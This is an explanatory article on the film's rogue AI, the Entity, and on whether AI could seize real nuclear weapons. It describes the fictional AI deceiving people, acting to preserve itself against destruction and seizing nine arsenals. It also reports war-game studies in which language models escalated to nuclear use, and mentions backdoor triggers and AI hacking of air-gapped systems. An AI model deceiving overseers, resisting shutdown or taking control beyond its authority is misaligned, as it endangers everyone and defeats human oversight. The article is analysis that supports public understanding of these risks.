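# Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning and the Entity's nuclear threat

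## The two films and the Entity

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* is a 2025 American spy film in which an artificial intelligence, the Entity, takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. Christopher McQuarrie directed it and wrote it with Erik Jendresen. Tom Cruise, who also produced it, plays the secret agent Ethan Hunt. It is the eighth film in a series that began in 1996 and is based on Bruce Geller's 1960s television show. Its story starts in the seventh film, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), which has the same director and writers.

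Both films center on the Entity, a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals against the will of the people who made or run it. President Biden watched the first film at Camp David before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023.

Cruise announced in January 2019 that he and McQuarrie would shoot the two films back to back. Paramount, the studio, dropped that schedule in 2021, but the story stayed in two parts. McQuarrie told The Writing Studio that he wanted more room for the characters and saw no point in squeezing everything into two hours and twenty minutes. He also required each film to work for someone who had not seen the other. *Dead Reckoning* opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. The sequel, first titled *Dead Reckoning Part Two*, lost months to an actors' strike and opened there on 23 May 2025.

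*The Final Reckoning* had a budget of $300–400 million and took $598.8 million worldwide, about two thirds of it outside the United States and Canada. Because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, the film may have needed about $1 billion to recover its costs, by the industry's usual rule of thumb. *Dead Reckoning* had cost $291 million before rebates and earned $571.1 million, also a disappointment for its budget.

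### The Entity in *Dead Reckoning Part One*

The first film opens in the Bering Sea aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian stealth submarine on its first mission. The crew use a two-part, cross-shaped key to switch on an AI defence system that learns from experience. Their instruments then show a hostile submarine attacking, and they fire a torpedo in reply. The AI has invented the other submarine and every reading of it, as Looper's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One's Most Confusing Moments Explained* points out, and the torpedo sinks the Sevastopol. Everyone aboard dies, and the AI escapes into the world's computer networks.

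The audience next hears of the Entity at a secret briefing in Washington. The heads of the American intelligence agencies tell Denlinger, the Director of National Intelligence, that it has become sentient and turned on the world's intelligence networks. It has already entered every major intelligence database and then withdrawn, presumably to show governments that it could return. It has spent years collecting private secrets, which it can use for blackmail or bribery, and it can impersonate anyone. One of the chiefs calls humans "the weakest link in any security chain", according to MovieQuotesandMore's transcript of the dialogue. In response, Film Obsessive notes, the agencies are going back to typewriters and old Cold War satellites.

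Every government wants the key. Its two halves came from the bodies of the Sevastopol's crew, and whoever joins them can reach the Entity's original source code. A government with the code could destroy the Entity or, more temptingly, command it. Hardly anyone knows where the lock is. Eugene Kittridge, the director of the CIA, wants the key for the United States. He expects the next world war to be fought over the last energy, drinkable water and breathable air, and he tells Hunt that "whoever controls the Entity controls the truth". Michigan Public's review of the film (2023) describes the prize as control of "the new world order to come".

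Hunt wants to destroy the Entity, which puts him at odds with every government, including his own. His colleague Luther Stickell, a hacker, thinks this also explains why the Entity takes an interest in Hunt. The other players all believe they can control it, so they don't threaten its existence.

The rest of the film is a chase after the two halves of the key, through Abu Dhabi and Venice to the Orient Express. On the train, Denlinger, who had seemed ignorant at the briefing, offers the Entity an alliance through Gabriel, the killer who acts for it. He proposes that they found a superstate and rule the world together. Gabriel hears him out and then kills him, since no other official knows where the source code is. Hunt escapes with the completed key and learns that it is connected to the Sevastopol.

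### Who made it

News reports have called the Entity both Russian and American. The first film makes it easy to mistake the Entity for Russian, because viewers first see it on a Russian ship, where a Russian crew turns a key, and American officials seem as baffled by it as anyone for most of the film.

The film explains the Entity's origin late and briefly, when Denlinger talks with Gabriel on the train. The Entity began as an American cyber weapon. Its makers put it aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian submarine, to test whether it could disrupt the stealth systems. They did not intend it to sink the submarine. During the test it developed a mind of its own, killed the crew and vanished. Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 – Who Is 'The Entity'?* reads the speech in the same way.

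The sequel keeps this version but traces the Entity's origin further back, to the third film of the series (2006), as Scott explains in *Final Reckoning's Wild Twist Just Retconned A Polarizing Mission: Impossible Movie*. In that film, Hunt recovered an object called the Rabbit's Foot, whose purpose was never explained, and gave it to his employers at the Impossible Mission Force (IMF), a fictional American spy agency. The sequel reveals that the object held the code from which the Entity grew. In 2012, Denlinger began using the young AI against foreign targets, including the Sevastopol.

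ComingSoon's *The Rabbit's Foot & Entity Twist in Mission: Impossible 8 Explained* gives the exact day, 29 February 2012, and adds that the Rabbit's Foot came from a Chinese laboratory. Scott mentions only scientists who lacked the resources to make anything of the code and does not say where they worked. Even if ComingSoon is right, the laboratory produced only a prototype, and the weapon that went aboard the submarine was American.

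The sequel also gives a motive for the sinking, which the first film does not. According to Looper, the Entity sank the Sevastopol to keep its source code, the one thing that could defeat it, safe on the seabed. The code is in a module called the Podkova. It is less clear how an American program's source code came to be in a locked chamber on a Russian submarine. ComingSoon's explanation is that the Entity encountered an unknown technology in the chamber and became sentient through that contact, which only partly answers the question.

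### What it can do, and where it needs people

In the first film, the Entity acts mostly through deception. It wipes faces from security footage that Hunt's team is relying on. In Venice, it breaks into the team's radio link, speaks to Hunt in the voice of his colleague Benji Dunn and steers him into a fight. Ilsa Faust, a former British agent, goes after one half of the key because she believes contacts inside MI6 have asked her to. Looper interprets the request as coming from the Entity, which needed someone competent to bring the key into circulation.

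In the oddest case, Benji finds what looks like a nuclear device in the baggage system at Abu Dhabi airport. To open its lock, he has to answer riddles and personal questions. When asked whether he is afraid of death, he says no, but has to admit that he is before he can continue. Luther recognises the questions as a psychometric test, used to build a profile of the person answering, so each step towards disarming the bomb also gives the Entity more to use against Benji. The bomb is a dud, but it still ties up the team because Benji cannot risk assuming that it is.

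The Entity also forecasts events. Buckmaster's *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* describes a villain that models probabilities and works through any computer system within reach. Gabriel trusts its forecasts completely, and they are good, but not as reliable as he thinks. The Entity predicts that his lieutenant Paris will betray him because Hunt has spared her life, so Gabriel tries to kill her. She survives, pulls Hunt out of a falling railway carriage and tells him about the Sevastopol. The prediction comes true, though Gabriel's attempt to kill her probably weakened her loyalty. Luther believes the Entity is counting on Hunt either dying aboard the train or killing Gabriel before Gabriel can reveal what the key unlocks, but neither happens.

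The film is vague about what sort of program the Entity is. One description makes it a network of AIs with several personalities that work as one, and Denlinger speaks of an enemy that "has no center". A program that is everywhere should not depend on a single module at the bottom of the sea, but both plots rely on this dependence because Hunt would otherwise have nothing to find.

The Entity's main weakness is that it has no body. It can lie to a ship's crew or a spy, but it cannot carry a key across Venice or open a chamber in a wreck. Looper describes Gabriel as the envoy who carries out its will in the physical world, and he has Paris and other hired hands to help him. Ilsa helps the Entity without knowing it, and so may the thief Grace, who takes her instructions from an employer she has dealt with almost entirely online. The Entity also cannot tamper with anything that isn't digital.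 The Conversation identifies paper archives and analogue communications as the team's way round it, and Luther leaves before the end to work off the grid.

The first film never establishes what the Entity wants. "Whatever its ultimate goal is, we're powerless to stop it," one of the intelligence chiefs says at the briefing. Denlinger assumes it would like a partner in government, and is killed as a result. Luther's theory that it is afraid of Hunt fits the events best, because most of its actions serve to keep the key away from the one man who would use it to destroy the program. But a wish to survive is compatible with almost any further aim, and the plan to seize the world's nuclear weapons appears only in the sequel.

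### Why McQuarrie chose an AI

McQuarrie's best-known remarks on the subject come from a 2023 interview with the entertainment site Collider, around the release of the first film. SlashFilm quotes it at greatest length, and shorter extracts appear in Dark Horizons and elsewhere. He dated his earliest conversations with Cruise about it to 2018 and 2019. They were looking for a new threat, and the series had already used most of the obvious ones: "We've done nuclear threats, we've done chemical threats, biological threats." The search led them to information technology and then to AI.

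In Gizmodo's *Christopher McQuarrie Talks Dead Reckoning's Timely Villain*, McQuarrie recalls telling Cruise at the time that two or three years earlier, most people would have found the idea "too intellectual". Gizmodo takes this as a sign that the two men had doubts in their first story meetings. Read literally, the remark is about earlier audiences and implies that audiences were now ready. Either way, the worry was whether a cinema audience would follow the idea. The two men do not seem to have questioned whether such an AI was possible.

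An AI is also an awkward villain to put on screen. Holt McCallany, who plays the Secretary of Defense in the sequel, told Bleeding Cool (2025) that a film's villain is usually easy to identify but that this one was not. He credited McQuarrie with making such a difficult subject plausible.

McQuarrie settled the choice by making a comparison with the Cold War. He had grown up during it, and Last Movie Outpost's *McQuarrie Talks IMPOSSIBLE Macguffin* reports his memory of how real the threat of nuclear annihilation had been. In his view, audiences brought that fear to *Top Gun* in 1986 and enjoyed the film because it reassured them that things would turn out all right. He described the same exchange with Cruise to the Associated Press, in an interview that Sentinel Colorado printed: "I said to Tom in 2019: What anxiety is it now?" His answer was unease about technology and its growing influence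 on people's lives. He told Collider that he wanted to give the audience a release from that unease, which is a dramatic purpose and does not commit him to the Entity as a forecast of what AI will do.

The timing was partly luck. The general idea may date from 2018, but by another account the Entity took shape only after Nicholas Hoult, the first choice for the human villain, left the production in 2020. Shooting on the first film ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release made AI an everyday topic. "What we didn't anticipate was the level to which it would accelerate," McQuarrie told the Associated Press.

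He has said much less about the turn to nuclear weapons, even though nuclear threats were first on his list of things the series had already done. In 2025 he told The Credits, in *Tom Cruise and Christopher McQuarrie's Final Dive*, that he was drawing on "an emotional moment in the zeitgeist", and he talked at length about the submarine sequence and getting people back into cinemas. He did not explain why the Entity would want the missiles. One possible reason, inferred from his childhood memories, is that the sequel joins the old fear of nuclear war to the new fear of AI.

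It is also unclear how early McQuarrie settled on it. Moreno (2023) reported in June, shortly before the first film opened, that he did not yet know how the second would end. Two years later he told The Credits that he and Jendresen had started with the ending and worked backwards, though he may have meant the ending of a single action sequence. Parts of the Entity's role certainly came late. ScreenCrush reports that McQuarrie added a new opening to reintroduce the Entity, because characters in an earlier cut discussed it before the audience knew what it was. He shot Hunt's confrontation with the Entity two days before the edit was final.

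## How the Entity takes over the world's nuclear weapons

The sequel opens two months after the train chase, with Hunt in hiding and the Entity now acting openly. It has corrupted so much online information that people have stopped trusting their governments or each other, and several large cities are under martial law. It also has a cult whose members believe it will rebuild civilisation after an apocalypse, according to the *Mission: Impossible* fan wiki. People's World notes in its review that they have worked their way into power structures around the globe.

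President Erika Sloane, a former CIA director, explains this to Hunt on a videotape, one of the old technologies her government uses to stay out of the Entity's reach. She asks him to give himself up and bring the key. He instead goes after Gabriel, who now wants to control the Entity, which abandoned him for losing the key.

### The countdown

Hunt learns the plan from the Entity when he climbs into the coffin-shaped steel device where Gabriel used to talk to it. Inside, he sees doomsday clocks, nuclear fallout and the end of life on Earth (The Ringer, 2025). The Entity knows that he means to destroy it. It tells him that Luther will die and demands his help in getting into the Doomsday Vault, an underground data archive in South Africa.

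The vault exists to preserve human knowledge, and GamesRadar+'s *The Final Reckoning ending explained* puts its contents at a billion gigabytes. A nuclear war would wreck the networks the Entity runs on, so it needs somewhere to survive the aftermath, which Film Obsessive expects to last for centuries.

By the time Hunt plays the tape, the smaller nuclear powers have already lost their weapons. Film Obsessive lists Britain, Russia, China and the United States as the last countries with secure arsenals. GamesRadar+ names North Korea, Israel, France and Pakistan among the early losses. It doesn't mention India, but it counts eight of the world's nine arsenals as captured, so India's must be one of them. *Tom Cruise cuts off the internet for us*, a user essay on the film site Peliplat, lists China and Russia as the last to fall before the United States, which would put Britain just ahead of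 them. With the other arsenals captured, Sloane is the only leader who can still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Accounts of the deadline differ. The fan wiki gives four days, and Film Obsessive gives three. A reader's synopsis on The Movie Spoiler gives 72 hours in one place and four days in another. The count probably starts at four days, when Hunt sees the vision, and has dropped to three by the time he meets with Sloane at Mount Weather, the government bunker in Virginia.

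### Sloane's choice

At Mount Weather, President Sloane first asks Hunt to help the United States control the Entity. He refuses and asks her to let him look for the Sevastopol. Her cabinet and Kittridge oppose this, but she secretly sends him to an aircraft carrier in the Pacific with a note for its admiral. The note contains only a date, 22 May 1996. According to GamesRadar+, Sloane and the admiral both lost someone on a mission that day, and Sloane uses the date to show that she trusts Hunt.

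At this stage the president can back Hunt and still keep the option of a strike. Each arsenal that falls while she waits adds to the list of targets, but she doesn't have to commit to either course yet. She has to decide in the last twenty minutes or so before the Entity reaches the American missiles, because after that she can no longer launch them.

Sloane's advisers want her to attack every country whose weapons the Entity holds and to destroy an American city, reasoning that millions would die instead of billions. The fan wiki calls the attack on the American city a sacrificial strike and says the film leaves the city unnamed. GamesRadar+ also includes one American location among the targets and describes this as "a twisted gesture of goodwill", presumably towards the countries that the United States would be bombing. In Jeremy's synopsis, Sloane picks the city.

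Some simple arithmetic shows how strong their case is. Let *M* be the number of people a successful strike would kill and *B* the number who would die in a full nuclear war. Let *q* be the chance that the strike destroys every captured weapon before it can fire, and *p* the chance that Hunt succeeds. Assume that if either plan fails, full war follows. The strike then costs *qM* + (1 − *q*)*B* lives on average, and trusting Hunt costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The strike is the less deadly choice when

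*p* < *q*(1 − *M*/*B*).

If the strike would kill 100 million people and the war five billion (invented figures, but in the range the advisers have in mind), the bracket comes to 0.98. The size of the sacrifice therefore hardly affects the answer, which depends mainly on whether Hunt is more likely to succeed than the strike.

SlashFilm gives the odds of Hunt's plan as "one in a trillion", and if Sloane took that literally, almost any strike would have a better chance of working. A strike is also unlikely to work, because it would have to hit the weapons of eight countries before an AI that works in milliseconds could fire them. If both chances are close to zero, comparing them does very little to help her decide. Even if the strike worked, she would have killed millions of people herself and started the nuclear war that the Entity wants.

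She closes the lid on the launch controls in front of her. "Today…I choose not to attack," she says, according to an anonymous list of the film's best lines, which describes the decision as an act of faith in Hunt. She then orders the American missiles offline, a third option besides striking or simply waiting. This would keep the ninth arsenal from the Entity, but it would also end her own ability to strike. The other eight arsenals would still be enough for an apocalypse, so preventing one now depends on Hunt.

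The president's order comes too late. One of her guards, an acolyte of the Entity, tries to shoot her. General Sidney, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is shot protecting her and kills the attacker before dying. The delay gives the Entity time to seize the American weapons too. It still doesn't fire, because it has not yet reached safety inside the vault. This gives Hunt a little longer, although the advisers had treated the loss of the last arsenal as the end of the world.

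### The trap

Hunt's plan has three parts, which are in different places for most of the film. The first is the Podkova, which holds the Entity's original source code and is in the wreck of the Sevastopol. Hunt dives for it after getting the coordinates from William Donloe, a CIA analyst exiled to an island in the Bering Sea. Donloe gives them from memory because Denlinger covered up the records of the sinking. The second part is the Poison Pill, Luther's malware. Gabriel steals it and leaves Luther underground with a nuclear bomb, which Luther reduces to a local blast that kills him. The third part is an optical data drive, also built by Luther, which the team has to connect to the servers in the vault.

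When Hunt joins the Poison Pill to the Podkova, the Entity starts moving into the vault to escape the coming war, but the malware sends it onto Luther's drive instead of the vault's own servers. According to the fan blog Ending Decoding (2025), the Entity will believe it is safe as soon as it is on the drive, and will launch the missiles at once. Grace therefore has 100 milliseconds to trap the Entity by pulling out the drive. She must wait until the whole Entity is on it but act before the missiles launch.

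Grace gets the job because she was a pickpocket, but quick hands alone would not be enough. She would have to anticipate the moment, because nobody reacts within 100 milliseconds. Athletics officials treat a sprinter who starts that soon after the gun as having guessed.

The Entity fails to see this coming because Luther built the drive in secret, in an off-grid laboratory, which left the Entity nothing to base a forecast on. It knows about the Poison Pill and expects Hunt to use it as a weapon.

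At the vault, Gabriel is waiting with another nuclear bomb, and Kittridge arrives with armed agents to take the Podkova for the United States. In the gunfight, Benji is shot and Gabriel escapes in a biplane with the Poison Pill. Hunt climbs onto the plane in flight and takes the pill back, and Gabriel dies trying to bail out. Hunt connects the two devices while falling under a burning parachute. Grace pulls the drive in time, and the world's power goes out briefly, according to ComingSoon.

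### Control, destroy or capture

For most of the film, Sloane and Kittridge want the United States to control the Entity, Gabriel wants to control it himself, and Hunt still wants to destroy it. Hunt does not trust any one person with such a weapon, and he fears that his own government would turn it on other countries.

Sloane replies that the Entity is so deeply embedded in the world's networks that killing it would destroy all of cyberspace, and she expects another war to follow. Hunt has no real answer until the drive offers a way to capture the Entity, removing it from the networks and leaving them intact.

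But capturing the Entity also keeps it in existence, and somebody has to hold it. In the last scene, the team meets in Trafalgar Square in London, where Grace hands Hunt the drive and he walks off into the crowd. Hunt, who would trust nobody with the Entity, now has it himself. As The Ringer points out, Grace has already told him she has faith in him to wield its power if the time comes. He refused to place that kind of trust in Sloane.

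The film does not reveal whether Hunt destroys the drive. The Federalist (2025) counts this as a failure to finish the story, while CinemaBlend insists that the ending is conclusive. The fan wiki calls the Entity "trapped and neutralized", and nothing on screen suggests that it can get out. If it did, Hunt could not trap it the same way again, because the Podkova burned out when it was joined to the Poison Pill, and the Poison Pill destroyed itself after playing a farewell message from Luther.

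### What the plot takes for granted

The story needs four things to be true, whatever the case with real weapons:

- **The arsenals can be reached through networks.** The Entity enters the command systems of nine countries from outside, and none of them manages to keep it out. Sloane's order to take the missiles offline assumes that disconnecting them would have worked if she had acted sooner.
- **A launch needs no human consent.** Once the Entity controls an arsenal, no officer or missile crew stands between it and a launch.
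- **The Entity wants humanity gone.** GamesRadar+ and SlashFilm both state this as its aim, and neither reports a reason for it. Its acolytes expect a new civilisation afterwards, but they may simply believe what it has told them.
- **It needs a refuge.** Without this, the Entity would fire as soon as it could, and there would be no final hour. Until it has shelter, a nuclear war threatens the Entity as much as anyone, so the old logic of deterrence works on it too.

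The second premise is hard to reconcile with the scenes at Mount Weather. The captured arsenals can be fired without anyone's permission, but the American one fires only if the President presses a button, and she decides not to. The film's best nuclear scene depends on the human control that the film removes everywhere else.

The Entity also depends on people. It needs Hunt to get it into the vault. An acolyte among the divers on the American submarine tries to kill Hunt before he can reach the wreck, and the armed acolyte at Mount Weather gives the Entity time to seize the last nuclear arsenal.

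### How critics read it

According to the fan wiki, Rotten Tomatoes counted 80% of 290 reviews of the film as positive, with an average score of 7.1 out of 10. Several critics thought the AI represented something more familiar than nuclear war.

Sight and Sound's *Could this be Ethan Hunt's last hurrah?* (2025) says "for AI and the internet read CGI and streaming." On this view, Cruise is defending real stunts and cinemas against digital effects and films watched at home. The heroes' reliance on videotape, Morse code and floppy disks supports this reading, as does the last chase, which uses old biplanes because the Entity can't get into them. The reading also fits McQuarrie's talk of getting people back into cinemas.

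It fits the ending less well. The review claims that Hunt gladly takes down the internet along with the Entity, but Luther's drive is meant to spare the internet. The Peliplat essay makes a similar claim, citing the smiling crowd in Trafalgar Square, where nobody is looking at a phone. That is a good observation about the film's nostalgia, but the networks are running again by then. The stunts also involve digital work, which Film Obsessive credits the effects company Industrial Light & Magic with making hard to notice.

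In *Impossible Reality* (Film Comment, 2025), the film historian Tom Gunning argues that the film celebrates the human body struggling against technology. He sees plot in an action film as mostly a pretext, a clothesline for the moments that make an audience gasp. His best example is Hunt's escape from the Sevastopol, when the advanced diving suit will not fit through the torpedo tube, so Hunt strips it off and swims. Grace's part in the trap also supports his argument, because the final defence against a superhuman AI is a hand pulling out a plug. Gunning wrongly says that the key and the Podkova combine to create the Poison Pill, but this mistake does not weaken his argument and may even strengthen it.

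Engadget's *Mission: Impossible should never have gone full sci-fi* (2025) complains that the Entity makes both films heavy with plot and that they have little to say about AI beyond a *Terminator*-style extinction. It also objects that viewers hear about a cult and a collapse of truth without seeing how either affects people around the world. The film partly answers this by showing the Entity's acolytes, one of whom Hunt tells to stay off the internet during a fight. But the most important acolytes are a Navy diver and a presidential guard, and the audience learns about much of the wider crisis from Sloane's tape. GamesRadar+, which is more favorable, has to assume that the misinformation and anger die down at the end, because the film never shows it.

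Engadget's other complaint is that the story turns Hunt into a messiah, the only man who can be trusted when no government can be. The Ringer similarly observes that the characters spend most of their time discussing how wonderful Hunt is while the world's nuclear powers are all poised to launch. Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, discussed the appeal of a lone hero against nuclear weapons in an episode of its film podcast. Sloane complicates the picture a little because she refuses to kill millions of people and nearly dies for it, though her refusal can save the world only if Hunt succeeds.

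## Whether an AI could take over real nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, equipment and communications through which a leader orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. The American system must meet two competing demands, that the weapons always fire if the president orders it and that they never fire otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) explains that specialists call this the "always/never" mission. The film's plot requires the "never" half to fail in nine countries within days.

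### How a launch order travels

Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines give the first warning of a missile attack on the United States. Ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later, and officers compare the satellite and radar data before telling the president how sure they are that the attack is real. Peter W. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional window for checking an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

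The president confers with advisers and picks from a set of prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase. Nobody else has to approve the choice. To prove who is speaking, the president reads a code from a card to officers at the Pentagon. They then send the launch crews a short coded message with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.

In an underground launch center, two officers compare the codes in a launch order with codes from their own safe. If the codes match, both officers turn their keys at once, on switches too far apart for one person to reach. Five such crews share control of 50 missiles, and normally at least two crews have to turn their keys to launch a missile. On a submarine, several officers check the order, which contains the combination to a safe holding a key they need to fire.

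The crews check that an order is genuine, but they can't judge whether it is wise because they don't know what the president has seen. Their check protects well against a forged order but does little to stop a real order based on bad information.

The equipment is an obstacle too. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 250 separate programs, sensors and other components in the American nuclear command and control system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) reports that the Air Force alone owns over 100 systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for AI-assisted targeting. Much of the system is still too old to run AI. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that relays launch orders.

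### Seizure, delegation and distortion

People who worry about AI and nuclear weapons may have any of three scenarios in mind. In *seizure*, an AI gains the power to launch nuclear weapons against their owners' will. In *delegation*, a state deliberately lets an AI decide whether to launch. In *distortion*, people still make that decision, but they rely on warnings, advice or images that an AI has made wrong or misleading.

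*The Final Reckoning* is about seizure, because no government in it gives the Entity its missiles. The clearest case of distortion comes at the start of the previous film, when the crew of the Sevastopol fire at a submarine that does not exist. Sloane's decision at Mount Weather is not a case of distortion, since her advisers seem to have their facts right and she disagrees with them about what to do. Neither film really depicts delegation. The Russian crew switch on an AI defence system, but they fire the torpedo themselves.

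A government can rule out delegating control of its nuclear weapons to an AI by keeping a promise not to do so, but that promise will not stop a program that breaks in.

### Could an AI break in?

The film assumes that an AI can reach the arsenals through computer networks. AI has become much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help, though nobody was defending it. But unlike a company network, which is built to connect people and machines, a nuclear launch system is secret, purpose-built and off the public internet, and its last step is two officers turning keys.

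Computers kept off the internet can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, and it probably got in on a USB stick. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop worried that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the nuclear system. They suggested physically separating networks to keep agents from spreading. One idea raised there was that an AI might take over and *prevent* a launch. It would not need launch codes or an obedient crew to do this, but it would have to silence many backup channels.

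Old technology will also offer less protection as the United States modernises the whole system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) mentions proposals to build commercial technology into it.

The film's second premise, that a launch needs no human consent, is much harder to defend. Even if the Entity got into the American network and imitated the president's voice perfectly, it would also need the code that proves the president's identity. It could recruit insiders, as it does in the film, but one armed guard would not be enough. It would need at least four officers in two launch centers, and they would still lack the codes that unlock the missiles.

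Less is publicly known about the other eight countries' nuclear systems. Shanahan thinks that in some of them, these systems are even less clearly separated from ordinary military networks than in the United States. The American safeguards are therefore no guide to how well every arsenal would resist a takeover. But the Entity needs the safeguards in all nine countries to fail, including the strongest.

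Specialists mostly worry about AI failures that require no wish to end humanity. An AI agent may follow the wording of its instructions while defeating their purpose. An attacker can also train a model to behave well until a hidden trigger appears. Either fault would be serious in a nuclear system, but neither involves a plan like the Entity's to wipe out humanity and wait in a vault.

Hacking could still make nuclear war more likely through how leaders respond to it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study co-written by the Stanford political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, used war games to examine cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. The greater danger was that leaders, overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy, would attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. A lesser danger was that leaders who feared their own systems would be hacked would automate the launch or let subordinates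 launch without further orders.

### Would a government hand over the decision?

Singer, who writes about the future of war, thinks an AI could not take over real nuclear weapons. In his essay for AI Frontiers, he lists *Mission: Impossible* among the stories that have focused attention on the wrong danger. Some of his reasons are technical. An AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist false data from an enemy, which is hard to achieve, and would have no real nuclear wars to learn from.

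Singer's main argument is that political leaders do not give away the most important decision they will ever make, and that an elected leader who tried would soon be out of office. He expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He also argues that armies want AI to find moving targets quickly, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

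The Soviet Union came closer to delegation than this suggests. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to send out an order to retaliate even if a first strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis, and officers in a bunker still made the final decision. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former American official, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. But he expects that once they are flying, AI will make many decisions, possibly including some launches. Singer's argument is strongest for the first use of nuclear weapons and less certain for later decisions.

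Singer's argument also covers only a leader's reasons not to hand control to an AI, but the Entity takes control without permission. An AI that broke in would not need a president's confidence or voters' approval. It would have to get past codes, crews and separate equipment, which Singer hardly discusses.

### What the King's College war games measured

Singer was responding in part to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study that had produced headlines about bloodthirsty AI. In the study, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender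 to all-out nuclear war.

The headlines focused on 95%, a figure Payne uses for two different counts. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising the possibility of using weapons or moving them forward. The other is the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. Both equal 20 games in 21. Singer is wrong to say that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, because the figure counts games, and a single such action was enough for a long game to be counted.

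The count of nuclear use may also be slightly too high. It includes every game in which a model went past a certain point on the scale of actions, but two of the actions past that point are only threats to destroy cities. Models reached all-out war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a rule simulating accidents then raised to the top of the scale.

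Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more likely to cross the threshold for tactical use, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In the film, by contrast, Sloane has only minutes left and does not launch. But some of the scenarios pushed the models hard toward striking. In one, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation.

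Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like these provide evidence about language models and very little about human leaders. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the models are trained on published writing about nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Officials voice many of their doubts in private, so the models aren't trained on them.

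An earlier study co-written by Schneider, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), found a similar tendency in older models. All five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

This is a good reason not to delegate launch authority to an AI, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI could seize it. Each of Payne's models starts the game as a head of state with the authority to launch, so it never has to take control of the weapons, which is the hardest part of the Entity's plan. Payne does not claim otherwise. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already advise human strategists, a role in which a tendency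 to escalate could do harm even without launch authority.

### When people decide on bad information

Joshua Keating, who covers foreign policy for Vox, came to a similar view after months of reporting. He says in Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite* that an AI taking over nuclear weapons is "a theoretical concern" for now. He worries more that the officials in charge won't understand how their AI tools work or how those tools affect their decisions.

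Keating cites Cold War false alarms in Anderson, Keating and Patja's podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026). In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw what looked like an American missile launch, suspected an error and did not treat it as an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the warning. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken one night with news of a Soviet launch. He waited a few minutes before disturbing the president, and the alarm proved false. Both men doubted their machines, and Keating fears that people will doubt better machines less, a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

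How much AI is already in nuclear command and control systems depends on what counts as AI. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 report, AI is already there, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The report counts older, rule-based software and narrow tools that merge sensor data as AI, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

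Shanahan is more concerned about AI outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence on an enemy's troop movements. The summary would then go into a wider assessment that shapes the options presented to the president, and by then nobody may know that an AI was involved. An enemy could add to the confusion with faked recordings of leaders. In a crisis lasting minutes, nobody would have time to trace any of this.

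Singer's list of real dangers overlaps with this one. He fears an AI arms race in which each side believes falling behind means losing for good. He expects leaders to miscalculate, partly because they can't count an enemy's AI the way they count its warheads. He also thinks hypersonic weapons, which use AI to maneuver around defenses, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. This last claim may be too strong, because satellites would still detect the launch even if radars picked up the weapon late.

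But people do not always defer to machines. In a war game at Stanford's Hoover Institution about a crisis over Taiwan, Keating and the other players had an AI targeting system that could fire on American ships. His team turned it on, but essentially everyone who played wanted a person to approve each shot. He also mentions research that found West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less prone to automation bias than the general public.

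Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, suggests on ChinaTalk that AI might even help, because faster detection could give a president more time to think. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop saw the same possibility but feared that quick answers from a machine would instead encourage quick decisions.

### Promises of human control

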